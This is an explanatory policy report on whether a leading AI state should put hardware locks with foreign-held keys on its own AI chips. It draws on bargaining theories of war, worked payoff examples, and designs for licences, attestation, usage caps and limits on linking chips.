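# Hardware Locks and Foreign-Held Keys on a Leading State's Own AI Chips

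## Why a leading state might lock its own AI chips, and how a chip lock works

A hardware lock on an AI chip is a mechanism, in or near the chip, that blocks or limits the chip's work unless set conditions hold. Governments and researchers have mostly discussed such locks for chips that one country sells to another. In a less familiar proposal, the state with the most advanced AI and the most computing capacity (the leader) locks the chips in its own data centres. It gives some of the keys to the state it wants to reassure (the rival) or to neutral parties. The leader then cannot do certain things on its own chips without permission from abroad. For example, it might need a foreign signature before starting a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above an agreed size. The states or bodies whose signatures count are the keyholders.

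No state has locked its own AI chips with foreign-held keys. Some of the parts are already in commercial products, but the complete design exists only on paper. The reasons to think it might help come from theories of why states go to war.

A leading state has a selfish reason to consider locking its own AI chips, because a lead that looks about to become permanent may provoke its rival to act while it still can. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, raise this worry about AI. If AI systems speed up AI research itself, a leading state could pull far ahead in a short time, and its rivals might take military action to prevent that. Petrie and colleagues call all such risks speculative to various degrees. The problem is much older than AI, though, and political scientists have analyzed its structure in some detail.

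### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the winner would have liked to keep, so for any war there should be some settlement that both sides would have preferred to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments do not always find it. The first is that states have private information about their own strength and resolve, which they have reason to hide or exaggerate. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

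A commitment problem can arise even when neither state is malicious or misunderstands the other. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states know each other's motives and strength exactly, but one is rising. Once it has risen, it will ask for more, and no higher authority can hold it to an earlier promise. The declining state foresees this. Even if it never expects an invasion, it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later.

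Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and in principle Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He argues that this fear probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, but does not claim that it caused the war on its own.

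### A worked example

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as territory, trade or influence. If they go to war, the winner permanently takes the whole stake. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it (0.9 is the discount factor), so holding the whole stake forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The rival would win a war today with probability 0.4, and war would cost it 0.1 of the stake in each period. Fighting now would give it 0.3 per period, worth 0.3/0.1 = 3 in total. Some peaceful deals would be better for both sides. For example, if the rival permanently received 35% of the stake and the leader 65%, the rival would have 3.5 and the leader 6.5. The leader would get at most 6 from a war, which it would win with probability 0.6.

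Now suppose the leader's AI programme will cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.1 from the next period on. A war at that point would bring the rival 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 a period, so the leader could demand the entire stake and the rival would gain nothing by refusing. The most the leader can credibly offer today is all of this period's stake, worth 1, because it would have no reason to keep a promise to give more later. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the rival, while war now is worth 3, so the rival fights, and both end up worse off than under the 35–65 split.

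A lock works by limiting how far the rival's chance of winning falls later. If the lock holds that chance at q, the leader will have to leave the rival q − 0.1 in each later period, so peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (q − 0.1)/0.1 to the rival today. That simplifies to 0.1 + 9q, which reaches 3 when q is about 0.32. The lock can therefore let the rival's chance fall from 0.4, as long as it doesn't drop below about 0.32 in one step.

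Fearon's general condition gives the same answer. War follows when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the discount factor, and c is the declining state's cost of war as a lump sum. In the example c is 1, the discounted sum of 0.1 per period forever. Without a lock, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.21 and the right side is 0.01, so the condition for war is met.

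The leader gains from the lock as well. Suppose that war would lower its payoff by 0.1 a period too, and that the lock holds the rival's chance of winning at 0.35. The rival will then accept peace in return for three quarters of the stake now and one quarter in every later period. The leader's total is then worth 7, compared with 5 from war. Fearon argues more generally that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away or limit the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory let others make matching gains, in the same way.

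By the same arithmetic, the leader would gain from removing the lock once the dangerous period has passed, because it could then take the full stake in each period instead of three quarters. A lock that the leader can remove at will is therefore worth no more to the rival than the unkept promise was.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war and stated it more generally. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within a single period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the total after subtracting what each side could get by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If the rival's chance of winning falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over four periods, through 0.33, 0.25 and 0.16, the leader has to make very large concessions along the way, but the rival never does better by fighting.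 A lock that only slowed the leader down could therefore be enough to keep bargaining from breaking down.

Powell's version also shows that the figure of 0.32 depends heavily on the assumption that after the shift the leader dictates terms and leaves the rival no more than a war would. Powell instead considers the most that a rising state could credibly leave the other side, which is everything beyond what the rising state could take by force. On that assumption the rival without a lock still fights, though narrowly (peace is worth 2.8 to it and war is worth 3), and a lock would only have to keep its later chance of winning above about 0.12. Nobody can say how many AI chips correspond to any of these probabilities. The example is still useful because it shows that the rival needs a guaranteed minimum for its future position, and that the guarantee has to hold after the leader no longer has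 an interest in keeping it.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, examines why states do not always prevent war by limiting their own power. In his model, shifts in power never lead to war when countries can negotiate over the sources of their power, and he cites demilitarised zones and abandoned armament programmes as cases where they have done so. Such shifts lead to war only when something makes negotiation impossible or not worthwhile, and he names third parties, domestic politics and problems of fungibility. Fungibility looks like the hardest of these problems for AI, because the same computing capacity can serve a hospital, a search engine or an army. A chip lock is, in effect, an attempt to turn that capacity into something two states can bargain over.

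Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* offers a competing explanation of preventive war. It summarises work with Alexandre Debs on power shifts that a state causes by its own military investment, which they consider the usual source of large, rapid shifts. In these cases, preventive war requires uncertainty about the investment. If the other side can see the decision perfectly, the investing state expects an attack and holds back. Applied to AI, this would mean that the rival mainly needs to see what the leader is doing, and that a chip that accurately reports its use might do as much good as one that blocks forbidden uses. But such a peace depends on the rival's constant threat to attack and on its noticing in time. The argument also fits AI only in part, because much of the growth in computing capacity is commercial and would happen without any military decision.

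### Keys, signatures and licences

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Its firmware is the low-level software that starts first and controls how the rest of the chip behaves. A lock is mostly firmware, plus some counting circuits and a few numbers in memory that the owner cannot alter.

These locks all depend on digital signatures. A signer creates a matching pair of numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can have the public key, which can only be used to check whether a signature came from the matching private key. "Giving the rival a key" means that the rival creates its own pair and keeps the private key at home, while the leader builds the public key into its own chips. The leader's engineers can read the public key, but they cannot use it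 to forge the rival's permission.

A firmware lock does not work if the owner can replace the firmware. Secure boot guards against this by having the chip check its firmware's signature at start-up and not start if the signature is wrong. The technology is common on personal computers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the closest analogue of the operating licence, which matters more for this offer. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which the chip stops or falls back to limited use.

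A design by James Petrie shows how such a licence works. Each chip leaves the factory with a device number and the licence issuer's public key, both in memory that nobody can rewrite. The issuer writes and signs a short message containing the device number, a serial number for the licence and a usage cap, which is the amount of work the chip may do. The chip checks the signature to rule out forgeries, and the device number so that one licence cannot serve several chips. It also checks that the serial number is higher than that of the last licence it used, so that the owner cannot reuse an old one. A meter then counts the chip's work, and when it reaches the cap the chip throttles itself until the next licence arrives. Petrie would count clock cycles, the basic ticks of the processor, because they are fairly easy to track and approximate the number of operations in a training run reasonably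 well. Other candidates include energy, memory traffic and multiplications, and counting several at once would make cheating harder.

A chip lock uses an expiring permission because the owner controls every wire that leads to the chip. Petrie and colleagues point out that an owner could block a remote "off" command, so the only reliable off switch is a permission that runs out unless someone renews it. This point is decisive when the owner is a great power with its chips inside its own guarded buildings, because the rival can withhold a renewal but cannot send the chips anything that the leader does not let through.

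Attestation works in the other direction, from the chip to the outsider. The chip uses its own private key to sign statements about its identity, firmware or activity, which anyone with the matching public key can check. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions that Google already uses a hardware-based method of this sort to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The weak point is that an owner who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto another machine and sign any statement.

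The lock therefore depends on physical protection, for which O'Gara and colleagues define four terms. A tamper-resistant device costs more to break than some, but not all, relevant attackers can afford. A tamper-evident device doesn't stop an attack, but it lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that one has happened. A tamper-respondent device reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. A tamper-proof device is one that no relevant attacker could defeat. The difference between resistance and evidence matters more for this offer than for most uses of secure hardware, because the attacker would be the leading AI state, with about as large a budget as any attacker has ever had. Tamper resistance alone would reassure the rival very little, but tamper evidence could reassure it more if someone the rival trusts can inspect the chips.

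Parts of a chip lock already exist. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, so signed permissions have been demonstrated on commercial chips. Some commercial security modules, the small hardened computers that hold keys for businesses, already wipe their secrets when an intruder breaks in. But most research on protecting hardware has dealt with smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs heavy cooling, which makes it hard to seal in a box. CNAS says that commercial mechanisms are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version strong enough for use between states is feasible, but nobody has demonstrated one, and they expect that it could take several years.

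### Who makes the chips

An AI chip passes through several companies before it reaches a data centre. Nvidia, an American firm, leads in design, though Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also have design projects. TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, the printing of circuits onto silicon, with machines from the Dutch company ASML and others. TSMC also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor to its memory on a common base. O'Gara and colleagues note that these companies are mostly in countries allied with the United States, and that in 2023 high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all the chips the world produced. A lock on them would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected. At each stage, someone could build the lock in, weaken it or leave it out.

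### From locks on exports to a lock on oneself

The idea of governing AI through features of the chip grew out of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. CNAS explains that the rules had to cover everyone because neither exporters nor officials could reliably tell who held a chip once it had left the country. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. With the 2023 rules, the department asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions.

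Two reports from January 2024 took this approach. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* gave the operating licence its name. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, from RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, called a similar device offline licensing. Its subtitle refers to the export classification numbers from which a chip with such a device might be exempted. By December 2024 CNAS listed three leading candidates: the licence, a check on a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, and a limit on fast connections between chips, so that a buyer could not join them into a cluster big enough to train the most advanced models.

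In all of these cases, the maker restrains the buyer. The maker wants the lock to hold, writes the firmware, and keeps the signing key. The buyer wants to break the lock but has neither the blueprints nor a factory that could make an equally good chip without a lock.

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues applied the idea to agreements between states in reports commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate security chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can monitor what passes through. The guarantee processor can attest to what the accelerator has done and enforce a ruleset, which lists the computations the chip permits or forbids. The chip's owner alone might control the ruleset, or a group of states might have to sign any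 change. David Dalrymple's original concept was more ambitious, with the chip enforcing a multilateral ruleset by itself and reporting to nobody. Petrie and colleagues judged that this would at first be technically and politically infeasible.

One configuration in those reports comes close to the leader's offer. In what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment, an owner puts its own chips under a ruleset for a fixed term, cannot revoke it early, and can prove this to others. Several owners could each bind themselves on condition that the others do the same. Each could renew before its term ran out, so a failure to renew would give the others notice.

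The cryptography is almost the same as for exported chips, but here the lock must constrain the party that designed the chips, wrote their firmware and keeps them in its own buildings. The rival must rely on machines that it did not make and may never have touched. Keeping the design secret might help an exporter, but here it would leave the rival unable to trust the lock, so Petrie and colleagues want every party to be able to inspect the whole design. They concede that even then the first systems used for an international agreement would not be entirely trustworthy, because no foreign observer would have watched the chips being made.

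They also concede that a state able to produce chips can leave the agreement on its own by going back to producing them without the lock. No improvement to the chip could prevent this. They say the state could do so "gradually", and the pace matters because a second fleet of chips takes time to build. In the worked example, the rival could accept a fall in its chances over four periods that it would have gone to war to prevent in one.

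## Deciding what the lock must assure the rival of

In the worked example, the rival cared only about its later chance of winning a war. A designer needs to know what could lower that chance, because a lock can prevent one danger but not another. Writers on AI and war mostly describe three dangers: falling permanently behind, losing the nuclear deterrent, and being coerced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the fear of falling permanently behind to its extreme in a formal model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the best humans at most mental tasks. In the model, a winner that keeps control of its AI dominates the loser in every field, and the loser has nothing like the retaliatory strike that made waiting safe for the nuclear powers in the Cold War. This result depends on the assumption of total dominance, so the model is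 a better guide to what a frightened government might believe than to what will happen.

The second fear is that AI could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe these worries in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, along with James Fearon's doubts about them. Fearon thinks states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even an AI far cleverer than humans would struggle to overcome. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. The lock therefore has to reassure the rival even about fears that are probably unfounded.

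A state could also keep its missiles but lose its freedom of action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this "subnuclear dominance". Its examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. In a "strategic monopoly", by contrast, the leader also overturns the nuclear balance and controls everyone else's fate.

### A promise not to use the advantage

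The leader would most like to keep its lead and promise not to abuse it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), by researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), examines what that would take for the United States. Patell and Guest start from the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get one's way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible, but think foreign governments might fear it enough to attack first. "Restraint" is their name for a strategy in which the United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it could do so easily.

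They see two obstacles. Penalties for breaking the promise must still matter after AI has made the leader vastly richer and stronger, when a sum that looks enormous today might look trivial. The leader's intentions may also change, through a new government or the temptations of power. Gestures that require sacrifice help very little, because a leader that secretly plans to dominate will make them too, and has even more to gain than an honest leader from avoiding an early war.

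Patell and Guest express the problem of changing intentions as a comparison of two losses. The rival loses c if it fights now. If it waits, it expects with probability p that the leader will later turn on it, and it would then lose V. The rival holds off only while p is no greater than c/V. If being crushed would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival will tolerate at most a 10% chance of being crushed.

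Their options run from measures that the United States could begin soon to three that they call speculative (the last three in the table).

| Option | What the United States would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | State its intentions in regular talks and stress shared gains | Statements cost almost nothing to make |
| Model specifications | Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave | Developers cannot yet make AI systems follow them reliably |
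| Hardware limits | Use flexHEG chips to keep AI systems from having especially threatening capabilities | The chips may take several years to develop, and ordinary research ability can be threatening too |
| Appointments | Put people with a record of restraint in key posts | Rivals may not notice, and people change |
| Rules on government use of AI | Audit how officials use AI and make public any change to its specification | The rules add only a little to the cost of breaking the promise |
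| Secret weapons programmes | Give Congress fuller oversight of weapons developed with AI | The change may tell rivals that such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary |
| Escrow | Hand assets to a third party, which keeps them if the United States breaks its promise | A sum large enough to matter may be politically impossible |
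| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened |
| Automatic degradation | Arrange for important assets to lock or fail if the United States strikes first | The United States could build new systems without the trigger |

In the hardest case, the rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it. Patell and Guest say their measures would then probably not reassure the rival completely. Their conclusion is slightly more hopeful, as they think a credible promise may be feasible with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They expect better results in what they consider the realistic case, where the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one.

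Those doubts can reassure a rival for a while. Suppose the rival gives each of the three a one-in-three chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance of being crushed is then about 4%, below the 10% limit in the example above, so the rival waits. But as the leader's AI improves, the first two doubts may disappear, which would raise the chance to 33%. A promise that reassured the rival for years could stop doing so just before the leader pulls ahead. A lock would help if it reduced V, the harm that a hostile leader could do. If being crushed became only twice as bad as a preventive war, the rival could accept a risk of up to 50%.

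Chip limits appear twice among the options, first as the hardware limit in the table and then as a form of escrow. Under the escrow, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This resembles a foreign-held key, since in both cases someone abroad can take the chips out of use. But the escrow leaves the leader free to build whatever AI it likes until the breach, so it works only as a punishment, and losing the chips has to outweigh everything the leader could gain by domination. A cap on computing could stop the leader from getting into a position to dominate at all. Patell and Guest deliberately leave out that use of chip limits, because their subject is a leader that already has the advantage.

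### Limiting the lead or limiting its use

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes a balance-of-power guarantee, which stops any state from getting too far ahead in AI overall, from a sovereignty guarantee, which lets one state's lead grow but limits what that state may do with it.

States could give a balance-of-power guarantee by capping inputs to AI development, such as the number of operations in a training run, or by capping total computing capacity in data centres. They could instead cap what models can do, as measured by tests, or share access to the leading models. Aarne and Petrie also consider a single international project for all frontier AI, a limit on the size of armed forces, and a mutual veto.

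A sovereignty guarantee has two main forms. The leader could promise not to develop technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. The United States and the Soviet Union did part of this when they restricted missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The leader could instead promise not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others, which would also protect states without nuclear weapons.

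Leading states would much rather give the sovereignty guarantee, since it lets them keep most of the economic and scientific benefits of being ahead. A balance-of-power guarantee would require them to give up or share a large technological advantage. The rival prefers the balance-of-power guarantee because of the commitment problem. If it accepts a promise about the dangerous technologies foreseeable today, the leader's general lead keeps growing. By the time an unforeseen weapon becomes possible, the rival will be far behind in wealth and technology and have little left to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to use the military and economic leverage they still have to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early.

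The two guarantees are very different tasks for a chip designer. A chip can count operations, but it cannot determine what the results are for. Aarne and Petrie remark that it would be hard for a chip to determine even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. Research poses the same problem, because a calculation about materials could be used for a battery or a missile interceptor. Verifying a broad promise about the nuclear deterrent over the long term would require monitoring the leader's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this might become less impossible if AI on flexHEG chips ends up doing most research, though it would still be very intrusive.

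Input caps are much easier to build, but they weaken over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, a fixed cap would after three years allow a model that would have needed eight times the cap at the start. A leader with more computing capacity could also use the surplus to run AI research assistants, which would find these efficiency gains faster. So a cap on the size of training runs needs to go with a cap on total computing. Aarne and Petrie note that the second cap wouldn't require flexHEG chips, since tracking the supply of chips would be enough. Caps on results would not weaken as efficiency improves, but they need tests that a determined developer cannot game, and nobody has built such tests.

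A lock can therefore assure the rival fairly directly about how far ahead the leader gets, but only indirectly about the rival's own missiles or freedom from coercion. This makes the offer awkward, because the assurance a lock gives best is also the one that requires the leader to give up the most.

### A veto compared with a threat of sabotage

A mutual veto is the simplest balance-of-power guarantee to state. In Aarne and Petrie's version, each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to sign operating licences. A narrower veto would cover only new training runs that advance the frontier, or large new deployments of existing models, but would be harder to implement. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. Its purpose is to give lagging states leverage to make leading ones slow down or share technology. A leader that locks only its own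 chips is offering a one-sided veto, at least at first, because the rival's chips would stay unlocked.

Aarne and Petrie compare the veto to a less explosive version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a rival racing for dominance will sabotage the project before it finishes. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert tampering, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider war. Each state can expect this from the others, so none dares to race. They believe this is already the default situation and needs no long treaty negotiations. They also dismiss agreements to halt AI development, because nobody could verify them and states would break them unless threatened with force.

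The argument depends on data centres staying easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think they will, because burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise a project's cost to hundreds of billions. They still recommend formal understandings against such fortification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who were among the co-authors of the *Triple Risk* paper, are less confident. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they argue that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

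Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, collects several critics' objections and adds his own, taking the United States as leader and China as rival. He breaks the prediction into three steps. China must expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely, in his view). It must then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplied together, these give about 25%. The numbers are one analyst's judgement, but they show that the threat is far from automatic. He is doubtful partly because AI progress has no clear red line, so the leader can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. He also notes that China apparently has no long-range missile that the United States would recognise as non-nuclear in flight.

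A veto avoids some of these problems. Withholding a signature destroys nothing, and the leader's chips can work again as soon as the rival signs. The rival must also decide whether to sign each time a licence runs out, so it is harder for the leader to get small steps past it. Burying the data centre does not help the leader either, because the chips still need a current licence.

However, a veto affects only locked chips, while sabotage can reach any data centre. If the leader made new unlocked chips, the rival would be left with the same threats it has now. Sabotage is also dangerous for the state that tries it, so a rival would save it for emergencies, whereas refusing to sign carries little risk and could become a routine way to extract concessions from the leader. The leader would therefore probably want the veto to cover only the largest training runs, not the computing that hospitals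 and search engines use.

Delaney is sceptical of promises too, and finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards. To meet this objection, a lock has to prevent that advantage or slow it enough for the rival to respond. Once the leader has the advantage, a lock on its chips may no longer matter much.

### Writing the specification

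Nobody has published a specification for a leader's offer to a particular rival, but a first draft could be based on these arguments. The leader would run no single training computation above an agreed number of operations, and its data centres together would do no more than an agreed multiple of the rival's total computing. These limits would loosen only in stages that both sides agree in advance. The offer would also name the states it is meant to reassure and list the acts that count as a breach.

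The draft limits computing because chips can count it, and it uses two limits because either one alone could be evaded. Setting the second as a multiple of the rival's total ties it to the size of the lead, which a fixed number would not do. This requires the rival to reveal roughly how much computing it has. Both limits also need regular review as methods improve. A rule that could only become more permissive, which Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, would protect the leader from growing demands, but it would leave the rival unable to correct a cap that had lost most of its effect.

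Patell and Guest note that the rival may expect to catch up, in which case the leader's promise might only have to last until it does. They also warn that if the leader gets its escrowed assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. A lock with a fixed expiry has the same defect. If the lock ended all at once while the leader could still pull far ahead, the rival would face the kind of sudden shift that led to war in the worked example, and would have a reason to attack just before the lock ended. Loosening the limits in stages avoids this.

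What the limits have to achieve depends on the rival. Delaney observes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. A cap that gives China time to catch up would do less for Russia, which may care mostly about its nuclear weapons and might need a treaty on missile defence as well. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that one frightened state is enough to bring on an attack, so reassuring only the strongest rival may not prevent it.

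Breaches are hard to define because the danger grows gradually, while a rule needs a clear threshold. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that participating researchers were divided over red lines. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the runaway progress people fear. Another, formerly at a leading AI company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Trustworthiness probably matters more for this offer, since the rival must be able to recognise a breach without guessing at the leader's motives. The list of breaches could include running a locked chip past its usage cap, breaking a seal, refusing an inspection, operating an undeclared data centre, and making AI chips without the lock. Aarne and Petrie add a harder case, in which a government lets chips "go missing" by moving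 them to a secret site and claiming they were lost. The specification should therefore set a number of missing chips that counts as a breach whatever the explanation.

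## Choosing what the chips will refuse to do

The draft specification limits the number of operations in any single training run (the run limit) and the total computing in the leader's data centres (the total limit). The leader must then choose how to enforce these limits. The weakest option is for the chips to report what they have done without refusing any jobs. The strongest is for a guarantee processor to check each job against a ruleset and block any that breaks it. Stronger options reassure the rival more, but they take longer to build and let foreign keyholders do more damage to the leader's economy.

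The examples below all use one imaginary fleet of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, for a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would keep the whole fleet busy for 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. That run is 50 times the size at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

### Reports that stop nothing

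Attestation alone gives the rival evidence but no control over the chips. In O'Gara and colleagues' version, meters in a protected part of the chip record its activity, and the chip signs the totals. A training run spreads over thousands of chips, so the rival learns little from one chip's total and needs the leader to account for all the chips.

Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. The leader produces signed records of every job in its data centres to show that none of the jobs contributed to a forbidden run and that the records together account for the chips' full capacity. Idle chips sign a record too. The leader can then prove that no forbidden run took place, but only as far as the records cover the capacity. The example fleet can do about 1.26 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, so records that left 3% unexplained would leave room for a hidden run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That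 is less than a tenth of the 145-day run, but almost four times the EU threshold.

The records also have to show how jobs relate to each other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre serves users and 20% trains models, when the whole building is working on one large training run. A developer could also pass off successive stages of one run as several unrelated runs.

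Attestation is probably the easiest option for a leader to accept, because it gives no foreign state the power to stop the leader's chips. If Monteiro is right that visible arms programmes rarely lead to war, attestation may be enough in some cases. But the rival learns of a breach only when a report is wrong or missing. With monthly reports, the example fleet could do about a fifth of the 145-day run before the rival saw any sign of a breach.

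Some of the hardware exists. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep its contents safe even from the machine's operator, and the chip can sign statements about the software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that these features work for single chips but not yet for the clusters that train leading models, though Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will extend them to clusters. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use this kind of hardware to keep a credible record of how a model was trained. Petrie and Aarne think such records would probably not be secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access to the chips.

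### Usage caps

A usage cap releases the leader's computing in instalments. On the example fleet, an allowance of 30 days' work comes to about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, or 1.04 × 10²¹ per chip. The 145-day run would need five such allowances, so the rival would have four more chances to stop it after granting the first.

Allowances have to get shorter as the fleet grows. With 500,000 chips, the leader could finish the whole run in 29 days on a single 30-day allowance, and the rival could not stop it after signing. A weekly allowance would cover about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a quarter of the run, but the leader would have to renew the permissions of half a million chips every week without interrupting their work.

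The cap's unit also matters. A cap in hours is simple to check, but the leader can get more out of each hour through better engineering. If the useful work per chip rose from 4 × 10¹⁴ to 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 30 days would yield 1.56 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 1.04 × 10²⁶. A cap on operations avoids this problem but needs meters on every relevant circuit. AI chips have separate circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which is more accurate, and integer arithmetic, which is faster. A meter on the floating-point circuits alone would miss any work that the leader moved to the integer circuits.

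Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest is to reuse the performance counters that chips like the H100 already have for operations, memory traffic and power. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the firmware, so they offer the least protection against a hostile owner. James Petrie's design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential circuitry. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but every block is physically exposed. Putting the meter in a guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Ansari would use the existing counters for domestic regulation and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

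A cap on each chip works well for the total limit, because the rival can add up the allowances it has signed. It does much less for the run limit, because the meter would show the same number whether the fleet spent a month on a fifth of a frontier training run or on ordinary service to customers.

### Licences that expire

A chip normally receives a new allowance in an operating licence, which it checks before accepting. For a whole fleet, the leader would send the keyholders a list of device numbers and the evidence they had asked for. The keyholders would compare the evidence with the agreed limits and, if satisfied, sign the licences. The leader would then load the licences onto the chips.

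Petrie and Aarne point out that a licence can travel by any route, so the chips don't need an internet connection. A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, could bring licences into a secure building without letting any data out. Each licence can also state the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run, so the leader cannot avoid a new rule by never installing it.

Licences work best with attestation. The keyholders could wait to sign next month's licence until auditors had received evidence about this month's use. Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware and verification software might make this possible without new hardware. The rival would then have the information to recognise a breach and the power to respond.

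The leader could stockpile licences that expire only after a chip has done a set amount of work. If the keyholders sign a licence for 30 days' work every month, the leader could leave the example fleet idle for five months and collect five licences. These would cover 5.2 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for the entire 145-day run without further permission. Petrie and Aarne mention this risk and suggest requiring reports on use. An expiry date would also prevent stockpiling, but it needs a reliable clock inside the chip, which the owner could attack.

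The designers must also decide what an unlicensed chip does. In RAND's 2024 proposal, as Ansari describes it, the chip drops to 1% of its performance. The example fleet would then do the work of 1,000 chips, and the 145-day run would take about 40 years. *Secure Boot*-style checks might be enough for a basic licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) estimated that a firmware update could let existing chips support one within a year, provided they had certain fairly common security features.

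A licence that covers all use is effectively an off switch for the data centre, regardless of what the chips are doing. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest requiring licences only for particular actions, such as very large training runs. The chip would then need some way to recognise such a run.

### Limits on linking chips

One indirect way to prevent large runs is to prevent large clusters. In RAND's "fixed set" design, chips are grouped into pods and can exchange data quickly within their pod but only slowly with anything outside it. O'Gara and colleagues explain that each chip would connect only to the partners approved for its pod, test for unauthorised changes and stop working if it found any. They also describe an adjustable cap, in which every chip has a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners. The leader would need a signature from an authorised body to raise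 that number, and if the body lowered it, the chips would cut connections to meet the new limit.

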